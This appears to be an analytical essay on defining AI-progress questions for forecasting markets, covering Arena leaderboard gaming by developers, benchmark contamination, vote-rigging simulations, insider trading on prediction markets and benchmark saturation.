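Revenue is an appealing measure because customers usually pay for AI only if they expect some benefit. But it meets Dafoe's condition poorly, because it can stay flat while AI improves and rise when AI doesn't. If a company halves its prices and its customers buy twice as much AI work, revenue stays the same. A company can also earn more by hiring salespeople or adding AI to a product that customers already buy. An established company may lead in revenue long after a rival has built a technically better model. In the AI Digest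 survey, the forecasts were good for benchmarks but poor for revenue, which also suggests that benchmark scores and revenue are only loosely connected.

Criteria also need to define revenue. Suppose a company's monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December. It earns $18 billion over the year, but its annualised revenue in December, the monthly figure times 12, is $24 billion. A question with a $20 billion threshold would resolve differently depending on which figure counts. Private companies may publish neither figure, in which case the platform has to rely on press reports.

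The share of firms using AI is closer to everyday work, but a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot may count as much as one that has automated a department. The share also depends on whether firms are weighted by size. In a group of 90 firms with 10 employees each and 10 firms with 1,000 each, if all the large firms and nine of the small ones use AI, the share is 19% of firms, but those firms employ 93% of the workers. Adoption can rise because of cheaper software or pressure from managers, and regulation can hold it back even as models improve. Adoption also doesn't identify the best model, since a firm may use several.

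Work that outsiders accept is better evidence of ability, especially if they hold it to the same standards as people's work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) includes a question on whether AI will solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. If mathematicians accept an AI's proof, a Yes is unlikely to be a false positive. A No is much less informative, because AI could do much useful mathematics without solving any of these problems. The question also still needs a judge to decide what counts as "substantially assist".

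For less demanding work, the number of attempts matters. If journals mistakenly accept 2% of bad papers and someone submits 100 bad AI-written papers, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. A question writer can deal with this by requiring a minimum acceptance rate over a set of submissions registered in advance. Even then, slow reviews or a ban on AI authors could make the question resolve No regardless of the work's quality.

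### Several questions in place of one

Each of these measures can fail, so a platform can ask several linked questions and let readers compare the answers. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's team describe LEAP as such a portfolio, combining panel verdicts with questions that have more objective answers.

The benefit of combining measures depends on whether they fail for different reasons. In the earlier example, first place on the ranking raised the probability that Google had the most capable model from 30% to 66%. If a second measurement has the same error rates and its errors are independent, two Yes results raise it to 90%. If both always make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 66%. A benchmark, a panel verdict and a measure of accepted work are therefore likely to be more informative together than three benchmarks that developers train for in similar ways.

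Linked questions can also separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the judges. Titotal suggested asking people how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid", and how many panelists would do so if progress really were rapid. The three forecasters in the table above would then give different answers to similar questions about AGI. The organisers can score forecasts of the panel's verdict, but they can't score beliefs about AGI itself without deciding whether AGI exists.

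Readers who want a single answer still need a rule for combining the results. Suppose a contract pays if at least two of three measures give a Yes, and each has the error rates of the Google example, with independent errors. A payout would then mean an 80% chance that the important event had happened, compared with 66% for a single measure. But this rule makes the set a small composite index, and its author has to justify weighting the measures equally.

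## Can developers raise a score without a better model?

Combining several measures protects a forecasting question only if developers can't raise all of them without improving their models in ways that carry over to work outside the tests. A developer can raise a score without such gains by publishing only its luckiest result, training on the test's questions, or tuning a model to whatever the test happens to reward. People who distrust public rankings, and whose best-known example is Llama 4, think this happens often enough to make the rankings a poor basis for a question.

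### Llama 4 on Arena

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weights model. Meta announced an Arena score of 1417 for it, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers later discovered that the score belonged to an unreleased version that Meta had optimised for conversation.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. It said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the version was a customised model (The Decoder, 2025). In the same statement, Arena said it was adding the downloadable version to the ranking and updating its policies (Willison, 2025).

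The downloadable version did much worse. It ranked 35th when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Zuckerberg said, as Willison quotes him, that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He had a reason to belittle a ranking in which his product had done badly, but the gap between the two versions supports his claim. In November 2026, Arena listed a Llama 4 model, apparently Maverick judging by its position on the overview page, at 1327. This was 90 points below the score Meta announced, although ratings from different dates aren't strictly comparable.

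This episode would not have changed the outcome of a contract on first place, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was still ahead. But a question about whether any Meta model would reach 1400 could have resolved Yes because of a model that nobody could download.

Meta entered one model in Arena and released another, which a ranking's operator can forbid. It also tuned the entered model to win votes, which is much harder to forbid because users did prefer its answers. If Meta had released the tuned version, its high score would have been valid under Arena's rules.

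### The audit of Arena

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined how widely developers used private tests on Arena. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 battles themselves from January to March 2025, including the models' answers to questions about their identity.

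"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports 27 private Meta variants on the main board in March alone, just before the launch of Llama 4. Another 16 were on the image board. Google had ten private variants during the three-month study period, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Arena told each developer how its variants had scored, and the developer could release the best one without publishing the other scores.

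Frequent testing also gives developers data, because each battle shows them a real user's prompt. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weights models together received 29.7%. One reason was that Arena showed some models far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily share for a Reka model was 3.3%.

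To estimate the value of this data, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. Each copy answered the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a fixed test built from difficult Arena prompts. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
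|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell slightly. The training therefore made the model better at Arena's kind of prompt without making it more knowledgeable.

Old prompts help partly because Arena's users repeat prompts. About 20% of the single-turn prompts Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025 were duplicates or near-duplicates of others, and about 7% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January.

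The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's official list of retired models contained only 47. A retired model keeps the score it earned on older prompts, even if users now ask for different things. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through, while the mix of tasks was changing, altered the final order. A board with hundreds of models has many more comparisons linking its models, so one withdrawal should matter less. Open-weights models had gone out of use only modestly more often than proprietary ones, at 88% compared with 80%.

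Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the other developers on Arena. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. The counts are therefore stronger evidence than the researchers' judgement that Arena favoured certain companies.

### What the best of 27 gains by luck

Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model. They have the same true rating, but each meets different users and opponents, so their scores differ. In the October table, Gemini 4 Argon's interval of ±9 points implies a standard error of 9 / 1.96, or about 4.6 points. The expected maximum of 27 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.0. The best copy would therefore score, on average,

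2.0 × 4.6 ≈ 9 points

above its true rating. The gain depends on the number of copies and on how many votes each one receives. The next table scales Argon's standard error to other vote counts.

| Votes per copy | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 points | 16 points | 20 points | 23 points |
| 3,000 | 3 points | 9 points | 12 points | 13 points |
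| 4,892 (Argon's total) | 3 points | 7 points | 9 points | 10 points |

Nine points can easily change the order of individual models. On 18 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Argon by 5 points in the table published by Arena, but both are Google models, as was the model in third place. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Wonder, was 15 points behind Carbon. If Carbon's score stayed fixed, the best of 27 copies with a true rating equal to Muse Wonder's score would close that gap only about 1.4% of the time. The outcome of a contract on the second-best company would have been much easier to change, because Muse Wonder led Anthropic's best model by only 4 points.

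This gain disappears if Arena tests the chosen copy again and counts only the new votes. If Arena pools old and new votes, about half of the 9 points would remain after another 4,892 votes, and it would take roughly nine times as many new votes as old ones to bring the gain below 1 point.

Real variants differ, so choosing the highest-scoring one also finds one that users like more. If the variants' true ratings had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 would score about 22 points above the average variant. About 18 of those points would be a real difference in users' preferences, and the other 4 would be luck, which new votes would remove.

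Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena itself. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepts some of the recommendations but disputes most of the main claims. The largest disagreement is about how much private testing raises a score. In a summary box, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, but in the main text they report about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. Its own simulation, based on real Arena data, found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough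 calculation above gives 13 points for the same case, so LMArena's estimate is plausible as a measure of luck alone.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note written from Arena's side, argues that the researchers' simulation mixes this luck with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a developer find its best model. The second argument is reasonable if "best" means the model whose answers Arena's users prefer. It is less convincing if the question is about general ability, because the variant that wins on Arena may be no better elsewhere.

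LMArena also says, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores did not really differ. This doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who may publish the higher of two scores benefits from such random differences.

LMArena and the paper disagree about the share of open models mostly because they define "open" differently. LMArena disputes a figure of 8.8% and says the true share is 40.9%. The paper's estimate of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weights models gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number.

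LMArena responds to the criticism about unequal access by saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow everyone to test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear. It says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the scores, but the developers of those models still receive more data.

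LMArena's objection to the training experiment is stronger, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. However, that correlation is for models in general, and a model trained on Arena data could gain much more on ArenaHard than with real users. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can help with similar prompts, but not how many points it would add on Arena.

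In its first response, on X, Arena stressed that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison was disappointed that this didn't address the main problem, which is that a developer can test dozens of variants and release whichever scores highest. Arena also sells evaluation services to companies it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep large developers satisfied, although this doesn't show that it has changed anyone's score.

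*The Leaderboard Illusion* is in the 2025 programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the abstract there still reports the 27 variants. Acceptance is a sign of quality, but it is not a replication. The most direct check on the paper is still LMArena's own simulation, which showed a luck effect in the same direction but far smaller.

### What Arena changed

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* is a later version of the policy. A developer who offers a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the planned release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, or if the developer withdraws access within 30 days. In April 2026, Arena still let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that can affect a model's style) for public models under test. The later version no longer mentions this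 option.

These rules address the substitution in the Llama 4 case, but Arena has dealt less completely with lucky scores. In its reply, LMArena proposed calling a score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release, but only if more than ten variants had been tested at the same time. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for any model tested anonymously before its release. The label stays until the model has "enough fresh votes". In the policy, Arena doesn't specify how many votes are enough or state that it discards the earlier ones.

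Arena can discard votes when it chooses. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards, including code and vision, using only votes from 1 July onwards. It did not do this for the text board, which most of the contracts on the best model use.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the score of every variant and limiting how many each developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. Arena also still gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. It now keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles, as the researchers wanted.

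A question writer can go further than Arena and exclude preliminary scores, much as Polymarket excludes AutoEval scores. But then a model that really is the best may not count for the first weeks after its release.

### Training for a fixed test

On a test with public questions, a developer may not need luck. The questions, and often the answers, are on the web pages from which companies collect training data. This is known as contamination, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. Its score will be

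0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%

and a question with a threshold of 65% will resolve Yes because of the memorised answers.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, is a well-documented case. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI found that models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. It also examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

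At least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were therefore flawed. If a test rejects other correct solutions, a model that passes it may well have remembered the original one, so the highest scores are the most suspect. Landgrebe and Smith believe artificial general intelligence is impossible, which gives them a reason to emphasise bad benchmarks. But the audit came from a developer that had itself been reporting scores on this benchmark.

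Question writers can't solve the problem by accepting only "uncontaminated" results, because whoever resolves the question would often be unable to tell which results are contaminated. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method of detecting contamination works reliably in all settings.

Developers can also adapt the test setup to their model. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got much lower scores than OpenAI had published. Reiter calls OpenAI's changes to the setup gaming, though he allows that one could perhaps justify them. As with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, the higher score may be a fair measure of the model but is useless for comparison with models tested in a different setup.

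Developers can raise scores on fixed tests too, by reporting the best of several runs or the best of several checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). If a model averages 70% on a 500-question test, its score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. The best of 27 equally good checkpoints could then score up to about 4 points too high. The real figure is probably lower, because checkpoints of one model tend to fail on the same questions. Running the test again may not remove the gain, because the chosen checkpoint may just happen to suit those 500 questions, and only a test on new questions would show this.

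### Private answers and new questions

The least restrictive defence is to publish the questions and keep the answers private. A model can't memorise answers that nobody has published, but a developer can pay experts to solve the questions and train on their solutions. A developer that can submit as often as it likes can also work out which answers were right from changes in its score, so the benchmark's owner has to limit the number of attempts.

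Keeping the questions private too is safer, but most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so the test's owner has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their own models on Arena can collect every prompt sent to those models. The owner of a private test faces the same risk unless the developer agrees not to keep the questions or the owner stops using them after one test.

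The strongest protection against memorised answers is to write questions after the model's training has ended. This is expensive, and the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a model can gain five points from one edition of a benchmark to the next without any change in its ability. Arena gets more prompts for free, but the duplicates in Cohere's data show that many of them repeat earlier ones.

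Scores can fall steeply on material that developers haven't seen. According to Landgrebe and Smith, leading models scored roughly 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro uses commercial code that isn't public, but they acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 than on the public ones, but the hidden games may simply be harder.

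Neither comparison separates the effect of memorization from that of test difficulty. One way to separate them is to include an older model whose training ended before the public test appeared. Suppose the older model scores 50% on the public test and 45% on a new private one, while a recent model scores 80% and 65%. The new test seems to be about 5 points harder, so the other 10 points of the recent model's drop are probably due to contamination or tuning. This estimate is rough, since a harder test may not lower both models' scores equally, but it is far better than attributing all 15 points to cheating.

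### Which definitions resist best

| What decides the question | What a developer can still do | What protection costs |
|---|---|---|
| Arena score | Tune for users' taste, release the luckiest variant | New models have to wait for fresh votes |
| Fixed test with public questions | Train on the questions, choose the best run | Independent runs cost money and don't remove memorised answers |
| Fixed test with private questions | Train on similar tasks, perhaps keep questions seen in earlier tests | Outsiders can't check the questions or repeat the test |
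| Private test with new questions each time | Train on similar tasks | Continual work, and scores that are hard to compare over time |
| Composite index | Tune for several of its tests | More tests to run and protect |
| Work that outsiders accept | Submit many attempts | Slow results, and a No that says little about ability |

A private test with new questions, run by someone other than the developer, offers the best protection against memorised answers and selected results. It suits a forecasting question about which company leads this month, because all the models can take the same edition and their scores don't need to be comparable with last year's. A fixed private test is better for a question about reaching 80% by 2028, because scores must be comparable over time, though some of the test's questions may leak before the deadline.

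Both require forecasters to trust the owner. If a private test contains mistakes like those in SWE-bench Verified, outsiders may never find them. The owner can reduce this problem by letting independent reviewers see the questions or by publishing retired ones. A composite index limits the damage if one of its private tests is faulty.

Arena is more open to inspection than a public test and much harder to memorise. For a market on which company's answers people prefer, its remaining weakness is mainly the luck of selection, which counting only votes cast after a model's release would remove. That correction would not solve the larger problem for a market on which company has the most capable model, because a model that Meta or anyone else tunes to please voters will keep winning new votes.

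## Can voters and traders change or foresee the result?

Betting markets on Arena's ranking give a new group of people a motive to interfere with it. Companies can tune their models to please voters, but someone who only wants to win a bet could try to change the ranking without building anything. They need a model to be first only at one moment, such as noon on the last day of the month. They don't care which model is better, so they can choose the closest race, and they gain as much from pushing the leader down as from pushing a rival up.

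Others can profit without changing the ranking, because they know the result early. Staff at AI companies know launch dates, and staff at Arena see scores before the public does. Their advantage affects who is willing to trade.

### Simulated attacks on Arena

Arena's battles are anonymous, so an attacker first has to recognise models by their answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, built a simple program that identified most models with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated the ranking offline using about 1.7 million real votes and added an attacker who voted only when the target model appeared. The attacker needed 696 votes to move the second-placed model to first, 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model to first, and 557 to push the leader down to second.

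The attacker also has to submit many prompts that lead to no vote, because the target rarely appears. The 696 votes required about 45,000 prompts, or 65 per vote. Targeting a new model that Arena shows often could take far fewer. At 34% of battles, the highest daily share Singh and colleagues found, 696 votes would take about 2,050 prompts.

An attacker can also raise a model's ranking by voting in battles where that model doesn't appear, because Arena fits all the ratings together and every vote slightly changes the target's position. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that 20,000 votes of this kind raised a model by about ten places, compared with about four when the attacker used only the target's own battles. These figures assume that the attacker always knows which models are answering. In a smaller and more realistic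 simulation with 25 models, the average gain was three to five places. The main targets were middling or weak models, so the study is poor evidence of how hard it would be to reach first place.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, used about 100,000 public votes on 55 models. Many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the dataset, which suggests that a text ranking with 9.2 million votes would require about 184,000 manipulated ones.

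That estimate is too reassuring for a new model, whose score depends on only a few thousand votes. Suppose a model has won 2,500 of 5,000 battles against opponents of equal strength. Another 100 wins would raise its rating by

400 × log10(2,600/2,500) ≈ 7 points

If it had won 25,000 of 50,000, the same 100 wins would add only 0.7 points. Seven points is more than the 4-point gap between the second- and third-best companies on 18 November 2026.

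Fleisig and colleagues also simulated an attack in which every vote is honest, but the attacker asks questions in a language or field where the favoured model is strong. This raised some models by up to 15 places, and as few as 500 prompts were enough to change some ranks. A filter for dishonest votes would not detect this attack. Arena could sort prompts into groups and give each group equal weight, but somebody would have to choose the groups, much as the publisher of an index has to choose its tests.

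### Which defences worked

| Defence | Result | Weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend users who keep making the same choice | Removed about 80% of the gain from one simple strategy | Attackers can vary their votes | Min and colleagues |
| Compare each user's votes with normal voting | Caught attackers who voted at random in other battles | Missed attackers who otherwise followed the public ranking | Huang, Nasr and colleagues |
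| Discard very unlikely results | Cut a gain of about ten places to six or seven | Also removes honest upsets | Min and colleagues |
| Publish slightly altered scores | Exposed attackers who relied on the public ranking | Larger changes put models in the wrong order | Huang, Nasr and colleagues |
| Reject repeated prompts | Estimated to add about $2.20 to the cost of each prompt | Fails if a model is easy to recognise anyway | Huang, Nasr and colleagues |

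The fourth defence might be acceptable for a research ranking, but it is unsuitable for one that decides bets, because the random changes could determine who gets paid.

Arena's developers worked on the study by Huang, Nasr and colleagues. Arena already had bot detection and limits on how often people could vote, and during the study it began adding logins and further checks for automated users. None of the three studies included an attempt to change the live ranking, so they don't show how many rigged votes would get past the current defences.

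### When two votes decide first place

A ranking can be fragile even if everyone votes honestly. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing two votes from an old Arena dataset of 57,477 swapped first and second place.

In both votes, a leading model lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. In the Bradley–Terry calculation, the more surprising a result is, the more it moves a rating. If a model has a 91% chance of winning, a win raises its rating with a weight of 0.09 and a loss lowers it with a weight of 0.91, so one loss cancels about ten wins.

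Removing two votes at random would almost certainly not have changed the result, and the two leaders must have been very close. But traders most need a reliable answer when a race is close, and even a reasonable change to Arena's vote filters could unintentionally decide such a race.

Other rankings were less sensitive. Changing the leader required removing 18 of 10,501 votes on Arena's web development board and 61 of 24,469 on its search board. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, it required removing 92 of 3,355, or 2.7%. Some fragility is normal in any ranking with a close contest at the top. For example, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the leader in the same researchers' ranking of NBA teams.

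### What an attack could cost and earn

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated that an attack on a ranking with no defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the program that recognises the target. If Arena rejected repeated prompts, the 45,000 prompts in their example would cost about $99,000 at $2.20 each, but those for a new model that appeared in 34% of battles would cost about $4,500. Neither figure includes the cost of the accounts an attacker would need to avoid detection.

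The possible winnings vary widely between markets. Polymarket's market for August 2025 had $7.5 million in volume. Polymarket Explorer listed $1.81 million for the contract on whether Anthropic would lead at the end of June 2026, which was still open, and between about $850 and $4,000 per model for a market on the best individual model on 20 June 2026.

Volume is a poor guide to what an attacker could win, because it counts every trade and the same contract can change hands many times. An attacker can profit only from contracts that other people are willing to sell at a low price. In the market for 31 December 2025, an option called "Company B", a placeholder for a company that Polymarket might name later, had $447,000 in volume from 531 traders. Late in trading, 16,000 of these contracts sold for $16 in total, according to Polymarket Explorer.

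Kalshi's terms for TOPAI, its contract on Arena's top rank, set a "position accountability level" of 25,000 contracts per member. This is normally the point at which an exchange may question a trader's position, not an absolute limit. Buying 25,000 contracts at 20 cents each would cost $5,000 and pay $25,000 if they won. A $4,500 attack would raise the total cost to $9,500, so the attacker would need a 38% chance of winning to break even. If 20 cents was a fair price, the attack would have to raise the chance from 20% to more than 38% to be profitable. The $99,000 attack would lose money even if it guaranteed a win.

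Traders in small markets have little to gain from rigging the ranking, but they can easily move prices. On 20 August 2026, Orrery showed less than $1,000 of available orders in a contract on whether Claude Opus 5 would be the best model at the end of the month. The price had fallen 72 points in a day, to 17 cents. A few small trades could have produced that price, so it may have been unreliable for a journalist to quote as a forecast.

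### Has anyone done it?

There is no publicly confirmed case of someone changing an AI ranking to win a bet. In the January 2025 study, Arena said it was "not aware of any attempts" to manipulate its leaderboard. An anonymous internet user later claimed to have manipulated it with automated votes and made thousands of dollars from two markets. Arena replied that its defences would stop such an attack, and nobody has publicly verified the user's claim.

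Traders have interfered with the resolution of other markets. Polymarket settles disputes through a vote by holders of the cryptocurrency UMA. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States. Traders who had bet on Yes waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office, then pressed the voters to count an earlier agreement that hadn't qualified before. The newsletter calls this the only real breakdown of the voting system it knows of. Unlike an attack on Arena, which would change the data itself, this pressure influenced the people who interpreted the facts.

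### People who know the answer early

An employee of an AI company may know that a launch has slipped into the next month. If Arena has tested the model anonymously, the employee may also know its score. Together these facts can nearly determine a monthly market's result. Someone at Arena could know the scores of several companies' unreleased models, or know that a recalculation is coming.

OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation into prediction-market trades based on confidential information, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which cites WIRED. The company didn't reveal which trades were involved, so the case doesn't show that anyone bet on a ranking.

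Unusual Whales, a financial analytics firm, identified 77 suspicious positions on events related to OpenAI in 60 Polymarket accounts. In one cluster, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI presented its web browser. Such patterns justify an investigation, but they aren't proof, because some of the many thousands of accounts will make well-timed bets by luck, and an analyst who searches afterwards will find those.

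US prosecutors have also charged a Google employee with using confidential information to bet on Polymarket, according to Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *The Future Is an Asset*. Outside AI, Kalshi was examining a few small bets that correctly predicted the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026).

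Polymarket and Kalshi both announced stricter measures against insider trading in March 2026. Polymarket's rules now forbid trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and betting by anyone in a position to influence the outcome, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026). The last rule clearly covers an engineer at Arena, but it is less clear whether it covers an ordinary user who votes honestly while holding a contract, since every vote has some influence.

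SBC News (2026) reported that Kalshi began preemptively blocking politicians, athletes and "other relevant people" from trading in certain politics and sports markets. Doing the same for AI markets would be harder, because a sports league can supply a list of its players, but nobody outside an AI company knows everyone who has heard a model's launch date.

Employers are better placed to act. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* reports that GoDaddy has clarified that its insider trading policy covers prediction markets, and that Seagate has named Polymarket and Kalshi in its code of conduct. But it can be hard to tell inside knowledge from good research. Singh and colleagues found unreleased models on Arena by asking models who they were, and any trader could have done the same.

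### Do insiders improve the forecast?

Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is "bad for traders, but good for information-seekers". If a contract on a launch costs 40 cents and an insider knows it won't happen, the insider sells until the price is close to zero. People who lost money to the insider have reason to complain, but everyone who reads the price now has a better forecast.

The counterargument is that insiders drive away the people they trade with. Suppose a trader offers to buy and sell a contract that has a 50% chance of resolving Yes. Of every 100 customers, 10 know the answer and 90 buy or sell at random. If the answer is Yes, 55 customers buy, and if it is No, 45 do. A purchase therefore raises the probability of Yes to 55%, and the trader has to charge at least 55 cents to avoid a loss. By the same reasoning, the trader can pay at most 45 cents. If half the customers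 are insiders, the prices become 75 and 25 cents.

The uninformed customers pay for this difference. As they leave, the share of insiders rises and the prices move further apart, which drives away more customers. Eventually few people may be willing to trade, and the market may lose those who study public evidence and would have improved the forecast.

Prediction markets as a whole show no such decline. Monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from less than $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to Pew Research figures cited by Banyan Hill. But sports make up 81% of Kalshi's volume, according to Astral Codex Ten, so the total could keep growing even if AI markets lost their ordinary traders.

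Timing also weakens the case for insiders. The suspicious bets on OpenAI's browser came only hours before the public learned of it. A price that becomes accurate that late is little use to someone who wanted a forecast a month ahead. Insiders who trade earlier would help more, but they would also have more time to take money from other traders.

*Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports chief executive Tarek Mansour's view that transparent trading helps expose insider dealing. He has an interest in this view, but the OpenAI case gives it some support. Analysts found the suspicious accounts because Polymarket's transactions are publicly traceable, though they couldn't see who owned the accounts.

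### The US rule on manipulation

Under the US Commodity Exchange Act, a regulated exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The exchange usually certifies this itself, without having to wait for the federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), to approve each contract. Whether a contract on an AI ranking meets this standard may depend on how easily someone could distort the ranking. The simulations suggest that this would be easy without defences, but they don't establish whether it is easy with Arena's current defences.

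Kalshi's terms for TOPAI don't mention manipulation. They allow Kalshi to review an outcome before it pays, which gives it a chance to act on suspicious votes. But they exclude any revision of the ranking after the contract expires, so if Arena found and removed rigged votes the next day, the original result would stand. TOPAI is especially vulnerable to manipulation because a company needs to lead at only one of its daily checks. A contract that allowed a week for corrections would be safer but would pay out later.

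Outside enforcement may be limited. Santa Clara University notes that the CFTC has filled only one of its five commissioner seats and is in a dispute with states that consider these markets gambling. The listing rule applies only to exchanges registered in the United States, and Bloomberg Law reports that most of Polymarket's trading takes place on its offshore platform.

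## How long does a definition stay usable?

A measurement can also stop working when nobody interferes with it. Many questions about AI stay open for a year or more. By the deadline, the best models may have reached the top of the scale, or the publisher may have found mistakes in the test or abandoned it. In those cases, following the resolution criteria gives an answer that forecasters didn't mean to predict, or no answer.

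### Models reach the top of the scale

Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level math problems, in July 2025. The best score that month was 6.3%, or 3 of the 48 problems that Epoch keeps private (Wolf 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19% to 31% (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro raised it to 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

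In September 2026, Astra missed only one of the 41 private problems in a corrected version of the tier, scoring 97.6%. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology site, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch had declared the tier saturated after 14 months.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions. This probably doesn't explain the rise to 38%, because GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that OpenAI doesn't have and 25% of those it has.

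Saturation damages questions that open late and questions about first place. A question asked in July 2025 about whether a model would reach a high score by the end of 2026 still works, and it resolves Yes. For first place, each of the 41 problems is worth 2.4 points, and if models from three companies solve all of them, only the tie-break can separate the companies.

Asking for a number doesn't keep a question usable if the scale has a maximum. An October 2026 copy of Metaculus's question list shows a median forecast of 96.5 for the highest ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027, with half of the probability between 94.4 and 98.3. The answer can rise only a few points above that median, however much the models improve.

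### The test contains mistakes

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Together, these were 42% of the original 350 problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43.

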